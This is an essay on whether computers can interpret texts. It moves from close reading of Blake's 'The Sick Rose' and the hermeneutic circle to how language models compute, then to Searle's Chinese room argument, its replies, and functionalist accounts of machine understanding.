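# Can computation interpret? Machine understanding, judgement and the making of meaning

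## Interpretation, judgement and computation: what the question asks

Interpretation means working out and defending what a text, an act or an artefact means, where more than one answer may be defensible. Literary critics interpret poems, historians interpret events and judges interpret statutes. Judgement is related, and means deciding well in a particular case that no explicit rule settles. Many scholars in the humanities hold that only people can do either, while others see no reason why a computer could not. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, argued in 1950 that a machine able to pass for a person in a typed conversation should count as intelligent. For decades the dispute was mostly about imaginary machines. Now language models (neural networks that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to answer and reason) can produce a reading of a poem or a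 contract in seconds, and people have to decide how valuable such a reading is.

### What an interpreter does

William Blake's *The Sick Rose*, from *Songs of Experience* (1794), is short enough to show the whole procedure. In eight lines, a speaker tells a rose that it is sick. An "invisible worm" that flies at night in a "howling storm" has found the rose's bed "of crimson joy", and the worm's "dark secret love" is destroying the rose's life.

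This paraphrase already raises a puzzle. The literary scholars Attridge and Staten point out in *Reading for the Obvious* that vermin ordinarily kill a flower by eating it, but in Blake's poem love kills the rose. The worm also flies, which real worms don't. These oddities give a reader reason to ask what else the rose and the worm might mean. Almost at once, the rose suggests a young woman and the worm her secret lover. In *The Nature of Proof in the Interpretation of Poetry*, a 1962 article for teachers, the critic Perrine lists broader proposals: jealousy or concealment destroying physical love, experience destroying innocence, Satan destroying humanity, and analytic reason destroying imagination.

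Critics call this sort of work close reading, which is interpretation through detailed attention to wording and form. Dan Sinykin and Johanna Winant break it into five steps, according to Leonardo's *Close Reading for the Twenty-First Century* (2026), a review of their book of the same name. The reader sets the scene, notices a detail that needs clarifying, makes a claim about how that detail works in its immediate context, uses the claim to argue about the text as a whole, and connects that argument to a broader question. Readers need not follow this order.

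A claim about the worm then needs reasons, and Perrine offers two tests for judging a reading. A correct reading must account for the details of the poem without any detail contradicting it. If several readings pass, the best one relies on the fewest assumptions from outside the poem. Perrine illustrates this with an example from the Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley, in which the silver is gone, the window is open and there is a dirty handprint on the frame. A monkey could have taken the silver before a man with dirty hands looked in, but a burglar explains the same facts with fewer assumptions. Attridge and Staten propose much the same tests, which they call coherence and simplicity. Attridge imagines a reader who takes "dark secret love" to raise the question of race, and objects that nothing else in the poem fits that reading. Perrine rules out any reading in which the poem celebrates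 freedom's triumph over tyranny, because the rose has to stand for something good and the worm for something that corrupts it.

These tests rule out some readings but leave more than one. Perrine thinks a case exists for every proposal on his list. Staten is stricter and wants the poem to remain, first of all, about a flower and a pest. Banerjee (2016), in *'If she passes the flower of her age . . .'*, by contrast, reads the poem through Blake's other works and a long tradition of religious verse about roses and worms. He takes the rose to be both a seduced woman and the Christian gospel, which he says St Paul spoiled by carrying over the law of Moses. Perrine's second test seems to count against using so much outside material, though knowledge of what Blake wrote elsewhere is hardly an arbitrary assumption, and Perrine himself allows that some of the poem's accepted meanings come from Blake's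 other writing.

Such points require judgement. Attridge hears perfection in the word "rose", so he finds the title shocking. Staten replies that readers learn of the sickness from the title before any thought of perfection can take hold. A reader can confirm in a dictionary that roses carry such associations in general, but not whether they are active in this poem. After a long and friendly exchange, the two men still disagree.

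### The hermeneutic circle

Blake wrote "Rose" with a capital letter, so it could be a woman's name. Staten tries this reading late in the conversation, and it changes the sense of every part of the poem. The worm becomes a metaphor, and "bed" and "love", which had been metaphors, become literal. He then checks the details against this reading. If Rose's bed was one of "crimson joy" before the worm arrived, she starts to look like a prostitute and the poem like a lecture on venereal disease. But that doesn't explain why anyone would need to find out her bed, why the love is secret, or why the worm flies, so Staten drops the idea.

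This movement, in which a view of the whole revises the reading of a part and the parts revise the view of the whole, is called the hermeneutic circle, after hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpretation. The philologist Friedrich Ast was probably the first to describe it, in 1808, according to the philosopher Mantzavinos in *Hermeneutics*. The theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher adopted it as a principle in 1829. The circle also applies to the reading of a single line. Staten had pictured the storm raging while the worm made love to the rose, and thought the line a blemish because such a storm would tear off the petals. Then it occurred to him that the words might only describe the kind of creature the worm is, one that will fly even in a storm, which was how Attridge had read them all along. This removed most of Staten's objection.

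The only support for a reading seems to be another reading, which can look like cheating. Mantzavinos replies that the circle is not circular in the logician's sense, because nobody is proving a statement by assuming it. He also reports the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller's argument that astronomers face a similar difficulty in separating the facts that test a hypothesis from their background theory. Mantzavinos proposes that the circle may simply describe how a reader's mind searches for meaning when a phrase does not make sense straight away, which would make it a topic for psychology. If either of them is right, the circle gives no special reason to think that only people can interpret. Martin Heidegger, and later Hans-Georg Gadamer, tied the circle much more closely to human existence.

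### Explaining nature and understanding people

The idea that interpretation belongs to people owes much to an older dispute about method. John Stuart Mill held that human beings and nature could be studied by the same method, the search for laws. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) disagreed. He thought that the natural sciences look for causal explanations based on laws, while the main task of the human sciences (the humanities and social sciences together) is to understand what human actions and works mean. In an essay of 1894 he wrote that explaining takes only intellectual processes, while understanding takes "the cooperation of all the powers of the mind", which included feeling and willing.

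The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008) adds two qualifications that later users of the distinction tend to omit. Dilthey limited the scope of causal explanation in psychology and economics while keeping a place for it. From 1900, he also held that inner experience is not enough for understanding, even of oneself, and that people have to interpret what human beings have expressed in words, works and deeds in its historical setting.

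Dilthey was writing about sciences, but his view of understanding could extend to machines. If understanding a poem takes feeling and will as well as intellect, then a device with only a kind of intellect might classify poems, or explain how they came about, without understanding any. Applying this to machines requires the further premise that a machine lacks feeling and will and has nothing that serves the same function.

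Perrine is closer to Mill, and says explicitly that his two tests are the ones scientists apply to a new hypothesis. The positions are easier to combine than they look, since a test for readings does not tell anyone how to come up with them. Attridge thinks the most powerful readings begin with one reader's individual response, which draws on that reader's memories and habits, and that the reader must then put the response to others for agreement. Others can assess a machine's reading in the same way. The argument is over whether a machine has anything to bring to the initial response, and whether that matters if the reading holds up.

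### What a computer does

Computation is the rule-governed change of symbols or numbers. Each step depends on the symbols' form, meaning their shape or numerical value, and never on what they stand for. Philosophers call the forms and the rules for handling them syntax, and they call the symbols' meaning semantics. Turing illustrated this in 1948 with what he called a paper machine, a chess program in plain English for a person to carry out by hand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the instructions are for chess. The operator could write down a sound move such as "N-KB3" without knowing what it means.

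A language model is a computation in the same sense, though a far larger one, and nobody has written rules about roses into it. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Training has set these numbers so that tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors, so the vector for "rose" is closer to the one for "lily" than to the one for "gearbox". *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) says that people loosely describe such vectors as capturing a word's meaning, but that more concretely the vectors describe the contexts in which the word is likely to occur.

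At this stage "worm" has the same vector in Blake as in a gardening manual. An operation called attention then adjusts the vector to its context. From each token's vector the model computes three more, called a query, a key and a value. To score each token that "worm" may draw on, it multiplies the query of "worm" by that token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The weight on token *j* for token *i* is exp(*q<sub>i</sub>*·*k<sub>j</sub>*/√*d*) divided by the sum of that expression over all the tokens available to *i*, where *q* is the query, *k* the key and *d* the number of entries in each. The model mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the vector for "worm", which now includes information from "rose" and "sick". After some further arithmetic on each vector, the model repeats the cycle through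 many layers.

The model uses the last vector in the sequence to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities with the same kind of formula. Suppose the tokens "love", "life" and "fear" scored 2, 1 and 0 as continuations of "and his dark secret", and every other token scored too low to matter. Their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks a token, often partly at random, adds it to the text and runs again.

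All of a language model's internal values come from training. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts billions of these values to make the actual next token more probable. In post-training, developers adjust the values again by showing the model examples of good answers, having people rank its attempts, or rewarding it when a program can check that an answer is right. Post-training strongly influences how a model responds when asked for an interpretation, including how readily it commits to one reading.

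Kommers and colleagues call such systems "context machines" and argue that they do interpret, although differently from people. They see attention as an instance of the hermeneutic circle, with tokens and sequence each reshaping the other. The likeness is looser than that, because in most models that generate text, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The vectors for Blake's first line therefore don't change when the model reaches "love" in the seventh, whereas a person can go back and reread the first line in light of that word. A model comes closer to this when it writes out a reading and then corrects it, since each new token can draw on both the poem and the draft.

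Rule-governed arithmetic also does not exclude judgement in the sense defined above. The rules determine how the numbers change, but none of them specifies whether Blake's rose suggests perfection. A model that answers that question has decided a case for which it had no explicit rule. It may have decided badly, and some philosophers would add that real judgement requires caring how things turn out.

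### Three questions in one

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thought about Manhattan has it, and so does a thought about Harry Potter, even though he does not exist. The term does not refer specifically to intending to act; a belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the rain. Philosophers distinguish original intentionality, which a thing has in its own right, from derived intentionality, which it gets from those who use or read it. The printed word "worm" is about worms because English speakers use it that way, whereas a gardener's thought about a worm does not seem to need a reader. Hardly anyone would deny that a language model's output has derived intentionality, since people read it as English. The dispute is over whether anything in the machine has original intentionality, and the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a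 program can never be enough to produce it.

The question "Can a machine interpret?" may be about whether the machine's states mean anything to the machine, whether its interpretations are good, or whether people should rely on them. People often shift from one of these questions to another, but answering one does not settle the others.

Turing's paper machine, in which a person plays chess by following written instructions, shows that good output leaves the question of meaning open. Spectators who saw only the moves might conclude that someone in the room plays chess well, even if the operator does not know the game. Perhaps the operator, the instructions and the paper together know chess, or perhaps nothing in the room does. The quality of the moves cannot settle this, just as the quality of a reading of Blake cannot settle whether whatever produced it understood him.

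A reader can also find words meaningful and still interpret them badly. Perrine once gave students and colleagues a four-line poem by Emily Dickinson in which "ships of purple" toss on "seas of daffodil" until the wharf is still. None of them read it as he did. Nearly all saw flowers in a garden, with bees or butterflies as the sailors, while Perrine argued that the poem describes a sunset. "Daffodil" in the singular suggests a colour more than flowers, and nothing in the garden corresponds to the wharf. He later found that the poem was first published, in 1891, as "Sunset". An editor chose that title after Dickinson's death, but in a letter she herself called another poem with much the same imagery "Sunset". The words meant something to all of those readers, and on this evidence they still got the poem wrong. Even if someone proved that a language model has original intentionality, we would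 not know whether to believe what it writes about Dickinson. Someone who agrees with Dilthey may expect a reader without feeling to miss things in a poem, but people can test that prediction by examining the readings.

Whether to rely on a machine's reading depends on what the reading is for. Suppose a teacher sets *The Sick Rose* so that students will learn to stop at the word "love" and ask why it is there. A machine's essay might pass both of Perrine's tests, but a student who handed it in would not have learned to do that. A scholar who wants every appearance of the word "worm" in Blake can safely rely on a computer index, even though the index doesn't understand the word.

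## The Chinese room argument and the functionalist answer

In the late 1970s, some researchers in artificial intelligence began to say that their programs understood what they read. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) responded with the Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that no program could understand what it reads just by running. It is one of the best-known arguments that a computer's words mean nothing to the computer. Many of Searle's opponents have been functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does in a system and think it makes no difference what the system is made of.

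### Schank's programs and Searle's room

Searle aimed his argument at the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In an example from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, any reader would say no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a hand-built description of what normally happens in restaurants. Schank wrote in 1978 that one of these programs, SAM, understood stories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that it could build a linked chain of causes representing what took place.

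Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and that the program explains how people understand. He added in a note that Schank did not necessarily hold this view. Searle had no objection to what he called weak AI, which treats programs as tools for studying the mind.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with further rules for which symbols to hand back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions and the rules a program, but Searle knows none of this. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that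 his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He can answer that a man in the story did not eat his hamburger without knowing that the story mentions a man or a hamburger.

The people outside also send Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Judged from outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese, even though he has everything a programmer could give him for answering in Chinese. The room adds this comparison to Turing's paper machine, whose operator plays chess without knowing the game.

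The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the reasoning as a reductio, an argument that refutes a claim by drawing a false consequence from it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, and said that he understood English well, French less well and German less still. But his argument needs only some clear cases, and he clearly understands no Chinese. That seems fair. The problem is the word "system". The first premise is that whatever runs the program would understand, but the second is only about the man. The argument therefore works only if the man is the whole of what runs the program, or if nothing else in the room could understand when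 he doesn't.

### From symbols to meanings

Four years later, in a BBC radio lecture, Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, gave the argument a more general form. Its core has three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have contents: their states are about things.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

It follows that no program by itself is enough to give a system a mind. Searle insisted that this conclusion holds at any stage of technology, because it relies only on what a digital computer is.

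The room is meant to support the third premise, though Searle described that support in two ways. In the lecture he called the premise a conceptual truth and said the room only reminds people of what they already knew. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) says that the room demonstrated the premise, but also that the premise is at one level true by definition. Nobody denies that a symbol's shape is by definition different from its meaning, but it does not follow that a process we can describe entirely in terms of shapes has no meaning. A cell is alive even though a biologist can describe it entirely in terms of molecules, none of which is alive.

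Searle needs the stronger claim that no arrangement of formal operations could be enough for meaning, which a definition cannot establish. In *Could a Machine Think?*, a reply in the same issue of *Scientific American*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) say that the third premise carries 90 percent of the weight of the conclusion. The general argument is therefore no stronger than the thought experiment that supports it.

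Searle's conclusion is also narrower than people often assume. He claimed only that anything that thinks must have causal powers equivalent to those of a brain, and that a program can't supply them on its own. He allowed that people might one day build a thinking machine, perhaps out of silicon chips, and that Martians might think with green slime in their heads.

### Does the whole room understand?

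Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man does not understand Chinese. They say he is only one part of a larger system, like the central processor in a computer, and that the understanding belongs to the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols together.

Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and all the symbols, does the calculations in his head and works outdoors. He still doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Since the man now contains the entire system, Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

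This moves the system inside the person but doesn't show that the system understands nothing. A person can contain a system that does things he can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of catching a cricket ball, where modules in the brain solve equations that the catcher may know nothing about.

Searle anticipated the reply that the man's head contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He answered that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and Searle's critics had already granted that the man doesn't know what they mean. They were asking whether anything else in his head does, and Searle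 seems to assume that nothing else can.

Searle's better objection is that the only evidence that the system understands Chinese is the quality of its answers. He designed the room to test whether good answers are enough, so his opponents cannot simply point to them. He adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, and that anyone who says the Chinese system understands will have trouble denying that the stomach does too. This comparison is weaker, because a system that can answer new questions about a story must have states that vary with what happened in it, such as whether the man paid his bill. No labelling of a stomach's contents would give us correct answers about the story.

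Other critics, including Marvin Minsky, suggested as soon as Searle's article appeared that running the program may create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the whole system. This is known as the virtual mind reply. A games console can similarly run two characters with different knowledge and personalities. The philosopher David Cole develops the idea by imagining that the conversation moves on from restaurants and the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or his breakfast, and his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. If the program also handled Korean, the Korean answers might show quite different memories and include a claim to know no Chinese. One person can't have both sets of traits. Cole concludes that if there is any understanding in the room, it isn't the man's, and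 his ignorance is no evidence against it.

A character in a video game can run from a dragon without anything in the console feeling afraid, and a program might likewise keep up the character of a Chinese speaker without anything in it understanding Chinese. The physicist Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle, imagines a room the size of India whose inhabitants do the processing. He finds it very implausible that their work would produce a disembodied understanding that none of them was aware of. This is only a reaction, but Cole's only evidence against it is the room's answers. Cole's reply shows that Searle's reductio fails as a proof, because a careful supporter of strong AI never claimed that the man would understand Chinese, but it gives no positive reason to believe that anyone else in the room does.

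### Simulated brains and other minds

Another group of critics concedes that Schank's kind of program understands nothing, but proposes one that reproduces, synapse by synapse, the brain activity of a Chinese speaker reading the story. Searle responds by giving the man water pipes in place of the symbols, with one connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and once he has turned them all, a Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the simulation leaves out what matters about a brain, its power to cause mental states.

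The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the argument has a different basis here. In the original room, Searle could say from his own experience that he understood nothing. He can't do that for the pipes, so he relies on the reader's feeling that pipes don't understand things. Gottfried Leibniz appealed to a similar feeling in the early eighteenth century, when he imagined enlarging a thinking machine until someone could walk into it as if into a mill. A visitor would see parts pushing one another, but nothing to explain a perception. However, a visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't see an explanation either, even though brains think.

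The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips. Each chip has the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces, so the person keeps talking exactly as before. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn suggested, the person would eventually stop meaning anything by the words. It is hard to say at which cell this would happen, or how anybody would notice. The case is awkward for Searle but doesn't refute him. He could reply that meaning fades gradually, or that the chips might have the necessary causal powers, which he never ruled out. But he didn't say which powers those are, so nobody could check whether the chips have them.

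Critics have also proposed giving the computer cameras and arms to connect its symbols to real objects, such as hamburgers. This proposal raises the separate problem of how words refer to things.

According to the other minds reply, we credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do, so we should also credit a computer that does equally well. Searle answered briefly that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He thought the room had shown that what we attribute can't be just computation and its output, but this answer won't persuade anyone who doubts that the room showed this. He gave a fuller answer when discussing a robot with a simulated brain. He argued that we credit dogs with minds because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to us. He thought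 we would also credit a robot that behaved like a person with a mind, until we learned that a formal program explained everything it did.

This is reasonable as a rule about evidence, since a conjuring trick also looks different once one knows how it works. But explaining how something works doesn't always show that it isn't real. A complete account of the neurons behind a dog's behaviour would not show that the dog has no mind. Searle therefore needs an independent reason why a program is different, and the only one he offers is that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

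The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a further difficulty for Searle, based on evolution. Natural selection acts on what organisms do. If a creature that only processed symbols could behave exactly like one that understood, selection could not have favoured understanding. A defender of Searle can answer that understanding may be how brains produce the behaviour, just as flapping is how birds fly, even though aeroplanes fly without it.

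### Intuition and the magnet

Most of these exchanges end with Searle finding it obvious that something does not understand. The philosopher Ned Block, commenting on the original article, said its force depended on intuitions that certain entities do not think, and that such intuitions should sometimes give way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the room an "intuition pump". In a later exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, he said it was "full of well-concealed fallacies".

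One of Dennett's objections was that a man with a rulebook would take so long to answer that no one would call him intelligent, and that a creature that slow would not survive in the wild. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that slowness does not violate any condition on thinking. Maudlin seems right. If we met beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Still, slowness might distort a reader's judgement of the case, even if it makes no difference to whether there is any understanding in the room.

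Churchland and Churchland use a case from physics to show how that could happen. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a sceptic who asks him to consider a man pumping a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to the theory, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light, yet it is pitch-black. The sceptic concludes that electric and magnetic forces can't be sufficient for light. The sceptic is right that the room is dark, but the conclusion is wrong. The man is making waves of the right kind, but the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for anyone to see them.

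So Searle's room could seem to contain no meaning even if symbol processing of the right kind and scale does produce meaning. The analogy can't show that symbol processing does this. Churchland and Churchland agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, and they thought programs like Schank's had poor prospects. Physicists later explained why slow waves are invisible and fast ones are not, but nobody has a comparable theory of how symbols would produce meaning.

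### A running program is more than syntax

Searle's distinction between physical phenomena and syntax amounts to an answer to the magnet example. Electromagnetic radiation is a physical phenomenon, so physicists can discover that it has powers nobody suspected. Syntax has no hidden physical nature to discover, because the same program can run on silicon or on old beer cans powered by windmills.

His critics reply that this is true of a program on a shelf, which can't even add two numbers, but not of a program that is running. A running computer consists of a vast number of transistors changing one another's states. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false because following the recipe involves flour, butter and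 heat. In the same way, the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics might be true of written instructions but not of a machine that carries them out.

Searle had a response to this in 1980. Whatever causal powers a particular machine has beyond producing the next step, he argued, are irrelevant to the program, because the same program could run on something that lacked them. That disposes of powers peculiar to one material, such as the warmth of a chip. But it doesn't affect what every running copy has in common, namely the way its states depend on one another and on what comes in. Functionalists think that this organisation is exactly what makes something a mind. The recipe parody therefore succeeds against the short argument from syntax, and leaves open whether causal organisation is enough. (Searle later argued that computation exists only relative to an observer, which would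 undercut this reply if it were true.)

Searle also said that people who credit programs with minds confuse simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. The distinction is less clear for an artificial heart, which really does pump blood, or an artificial leg, which someone really does walk on. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Being wet doesn't depend only on organisation. Searle and the functionalists disagree about whether understanding does.

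### The case for functionalism

Even if every one of these objections succeeds, machines might still understand nothing. Functionalists also have positive reasons for their view, the first of which is that very different creatures seem able to share the same mental states. Functionalists typically define pain as the state that bodily damage normally causes and that a creature tries to escape. If pain were instead identical with a certain kind of nerve firing, an alien with different nerves could not feel any, however badly it was hurt, and it seems odd to decide that in advance. Similarly, a wedge and a brick can both be doorstops, because holding a door is what makes something a doorstop. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) finds the same idea in the study of animals and calls it the "cognition thesis", which holds that cognition can arise in systems with very different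 structures, provided they have the right arrangement. Researchers now use cognitive terms for bees, octopuses and even slime moulds. The paper also says that claims of cognition in AI are still controversial, with disputes over both the experiments and the data.

Turing's test is an older way to set aside the question of what a system is made of. Scientific American's *Electric Thoughts?* recounts that in 1950 he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether a computer could pass an "imitation game". He adapted it from a parlour game in which an interrogator asks questions to work out whether an unseen person is a man or a woman. In Turing's version the interrogator cannot see whether the answers come from a person or a machine, so a prejudice against silicon can't affect the verdict.

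Functionalists do not have to accept the test as sufficient. A machine that looked up each reply in an impossibly long list of stored conversations might pass, but nothing inside it would work the way a belief does. The philosopher Georges Rey defends a functionalism that also requires the right internal workings. He sketches a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and picture of the world, and translates between a natural language and its own internal one. He thinks we would need the same beliefs and desires to explain what such a system did as we use to explain a normal Chinese speaker. Searle's description of the room leaves out nearly all of this detail.

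To credit a machine with beliefs, Dennett requires only that we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals, which he calls taking the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer takes this stance when they expect it to protect its queen because it wants to win. Dennett thinks a machine that meets this requirement has beliefs in the only sense in which anything has them. In his view, there is no further fact about whether its intentionality is original or derived, because all intentionality is derived, including ours.

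This would dissolve the first of the three questions about machine interpretation, whether a machine's states mean anything to it. It also seems to attribute beliefs to too many things. Searle liked to recount that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", once said his thermostat had three beliefs: that it was too hot, too cold, and just right. A supporter of Dennett can answer that talk of beliefs adds nothing to a description of a thermostat's switch, whereas hardly anyone could predict a chess program by following its voltages. That is a good reason to find such talk more useful for the chess program, but it's less clear that a belief exists because attributing it is useful to an onlooker. My belief that it is raining doesn't seem to depend on anyone's need to predict whether I'll take an umbrella.

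The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have recently made one of the boldest claims of this sort about actual systems. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", which holds that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that believes, wants and wonders about things. They argue that observers make sense of chatbots by attributing a rich set of attitudes and abilities to them as a whole. Suppose a model reads *The Sick Rose* as a poem about jealousy, is given an objection about the storm, and revises its account of the worm to match. An observer would naturally say that the model believed one thing, saw a problem and changed its mind, and would find it hard to describe the exchange without some such words. Cappelen and Dever accept that their view requires philosophers to give up many assumptions about language and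 mind that fit only human beings.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees that traditional theories contain such assumptions, but it also holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a habit of seeing them as human. If so, people's readiness to attribute beliefs to a chatbot is partly evidence about people. The attributions would be stronger evidence about the chatbot if they led to predictions that a simpler description of the system could not support.

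### What functionalists still have to explain

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so they have to say how closely two systems must match to share one. In 1978 Block imagined the whole population of China reproducing the activity of a brain. Each citizen has a list of numbers to call whenever the phone rings, and the pattern of calls matches the pattern of neurons firing in a person who is in pain. It seems absurd to say that the nation itself, as distinct from its citizens, is in pain. A functionalist can accept that it is, or can look for a relevant difference between the phone calls and the neurons. The philosopher Andy Clark places the important functions at the fine-grained level of neural networks, which rules out Schank's scripts. It would not rule out Block's nation, because Block designed the calls to copy neurons.

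Functionalists also need to explain what gives a state its content. A state may play a complicated part in a system, yet this may not make clear why it is about hamburgers in particular. Some philosophers say that its content comes from its links to other states in the system, such as those for "bread" and "restaurant", while others say it comes from causal connections with real hamburgers. Both kinds of theory would allow a computer's states to have content in principle, but neither has won general agreement.

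Jerry Fodor, who helped to found the computational theory of mind, came to think that computation could not explain inference to the best explanation. Computation, as he understood it, works on local properties of symbols, but anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to such an inference. Interpretation can require this kind of inference, as when Perrine prefers the reading that accounts for every detail with the fewest assumptions. Fodor's doubt looks weaker now that language models can weigh a detail against everything earlier in a long text, though he might have replied that doing this isn't the same as explaining how people do it.

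Searle's account is also incomplete, because he did not say which property of neurons produces intentionality. He compared intentionality to lactation and photosynthesis, and said no one expects milk or sugar from a simulation. But chemists can define milk and sugar and check whether a process has produced any, and nobody can do that for intentionality. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the relevant causal powers lie in the patterns of connection that let a brain process information. If he is right, some other material could have the same powers by having the same patterns.

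### What language models change

In 2001, Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room as useless because it assumed a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker, which he regarded as science fiction. Language models have removed that objection, since they converse fluently in Chinese on almost any subject. If anything, this helps Searle, because his thought experiment is no longer far-fetched. Their fluency doesn't count against him, since he assumed in 1980 that the room's answers were perfect.

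Asking a model whether it understands doesn't help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words. When the questioner brought up Searle, it answered that his argument applied to it and that it did not truly understand meaning. Developers shape such answers in post-training, so consistent claims of understanding would be no better evidence than consistent denials.

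How the systems work has changed more significantly. Schank's colleagues wrote down by hand what happens in restaurants, whereas a language model has no hand-written script, and researchers can examine the structure that formed in training. Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026) bases a new criticism of the room on this change. Kim separates thought experiments that depend on the structure of a situation from those that depend on a picture of how some machine works. The trolley problem, in which someone must choose between one life and five, is of the first kind, because it is just as hard if we replace the trolley with a self-driving car. Kim argues that the Chinese room is much closer to the second kind.

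The picture consists of a fixed rulebook that someone else wrote and an operator who can't tell whether a question is about emotions or geography. The symbols in the rulebook are related only as its rules state, so "mountain" is no closer to "river" than to anything else. Kim says that this described the AI of 1980 reasonably well but does not describe language models, whose internal states mirror some structures in the world and can, to a limited extent, affect what the models report about themselves. Kim argues that an intuition about one kind of machine needs fresh support before anyone applies it to another, but does not claim to have refuted Searle or to have shown that models understand.

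Searle had already answered an earlier version of this point in 1990, when his critics were looking to neural networks, which process many signals in parallel. He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English and who carry out the operations of a network's nodes and synapses. None of them understands Chinese, and one man working alone can do any computation that the hall can do. A defender of the argument could therefore update the room by giving the man a language model's numbers and instructions for the arithmetic. He could work through every step of Blake's poem this way and learn nothing about roses, because the closeness of the vectors for "rose" and "lily" would be only a fact about numbers. Whether a programmer or a training run had produced the numbers would make no difference to him.

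This is a good answer on behalf of the man, but it faces the same objection as the original. The man's lack of understanding does not show that nothing understands, and the updated version makes it harder to feel sure that nothing does. A model with 100 billion internal values typically needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce each token. At one operation a second, the man would spend more than 6,000 years on a single token. We have some idea of what it is like to match shapes with a rulebook, but no idea what to expect from a process on this scale, so a confident feeling that it does or doesn't contain understanding is weak evidence. Searle himself denied having proved that computers cannot think, so even if his argument succeeds completely, it leaves open whether a particular machine running a language model understands anything.

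Kim divides understanding into three dimensions instead of treating it as a single thing that a system either has or lacks. The structural dimension is how far a system's internal states capture relations in the world, the self-modelling dimension is how far its reports about itself depend on its actual states, and the phenomenal dimension is conscious experience. On this scheme, language models have a good deal of structural understanding, a little self-modelling and an unknown amount of conscious experience. The room has almost none of the first two but plenty of conscious experience, because the man inside it is conscious. Kim therefore takes the room to show that consciousness alone is not enough for understanding.

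The division is useful, but this account of the room is doubtful. Even Schank's scripts captured something about restaurants, and a rulebook that matched a native speaker on every topic would have to capture a great deal about the world. The man's consciousness is also not the relevant kind, because he is aware of shapes and instructions but not of anything the Chinese sentences are about. So we can't use the room to determine whether being conscious of a sentence's meaning is enough for understanding it, or whether understanding requires consciousness at all.

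### Does understanding require consciousness?

In 2010 Searle said the room had shown that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality, though his original article had concentrated on understanding. Under his "Connection Principle", a mental state must also be able, at least in principle, to become conscious. Block responds in *Consciousness and accessibility* that few cognitive scientists would care whether the deep unconscious processes they study count as mental. Chalmers thinks consciousness was Searle's real subject from the start.

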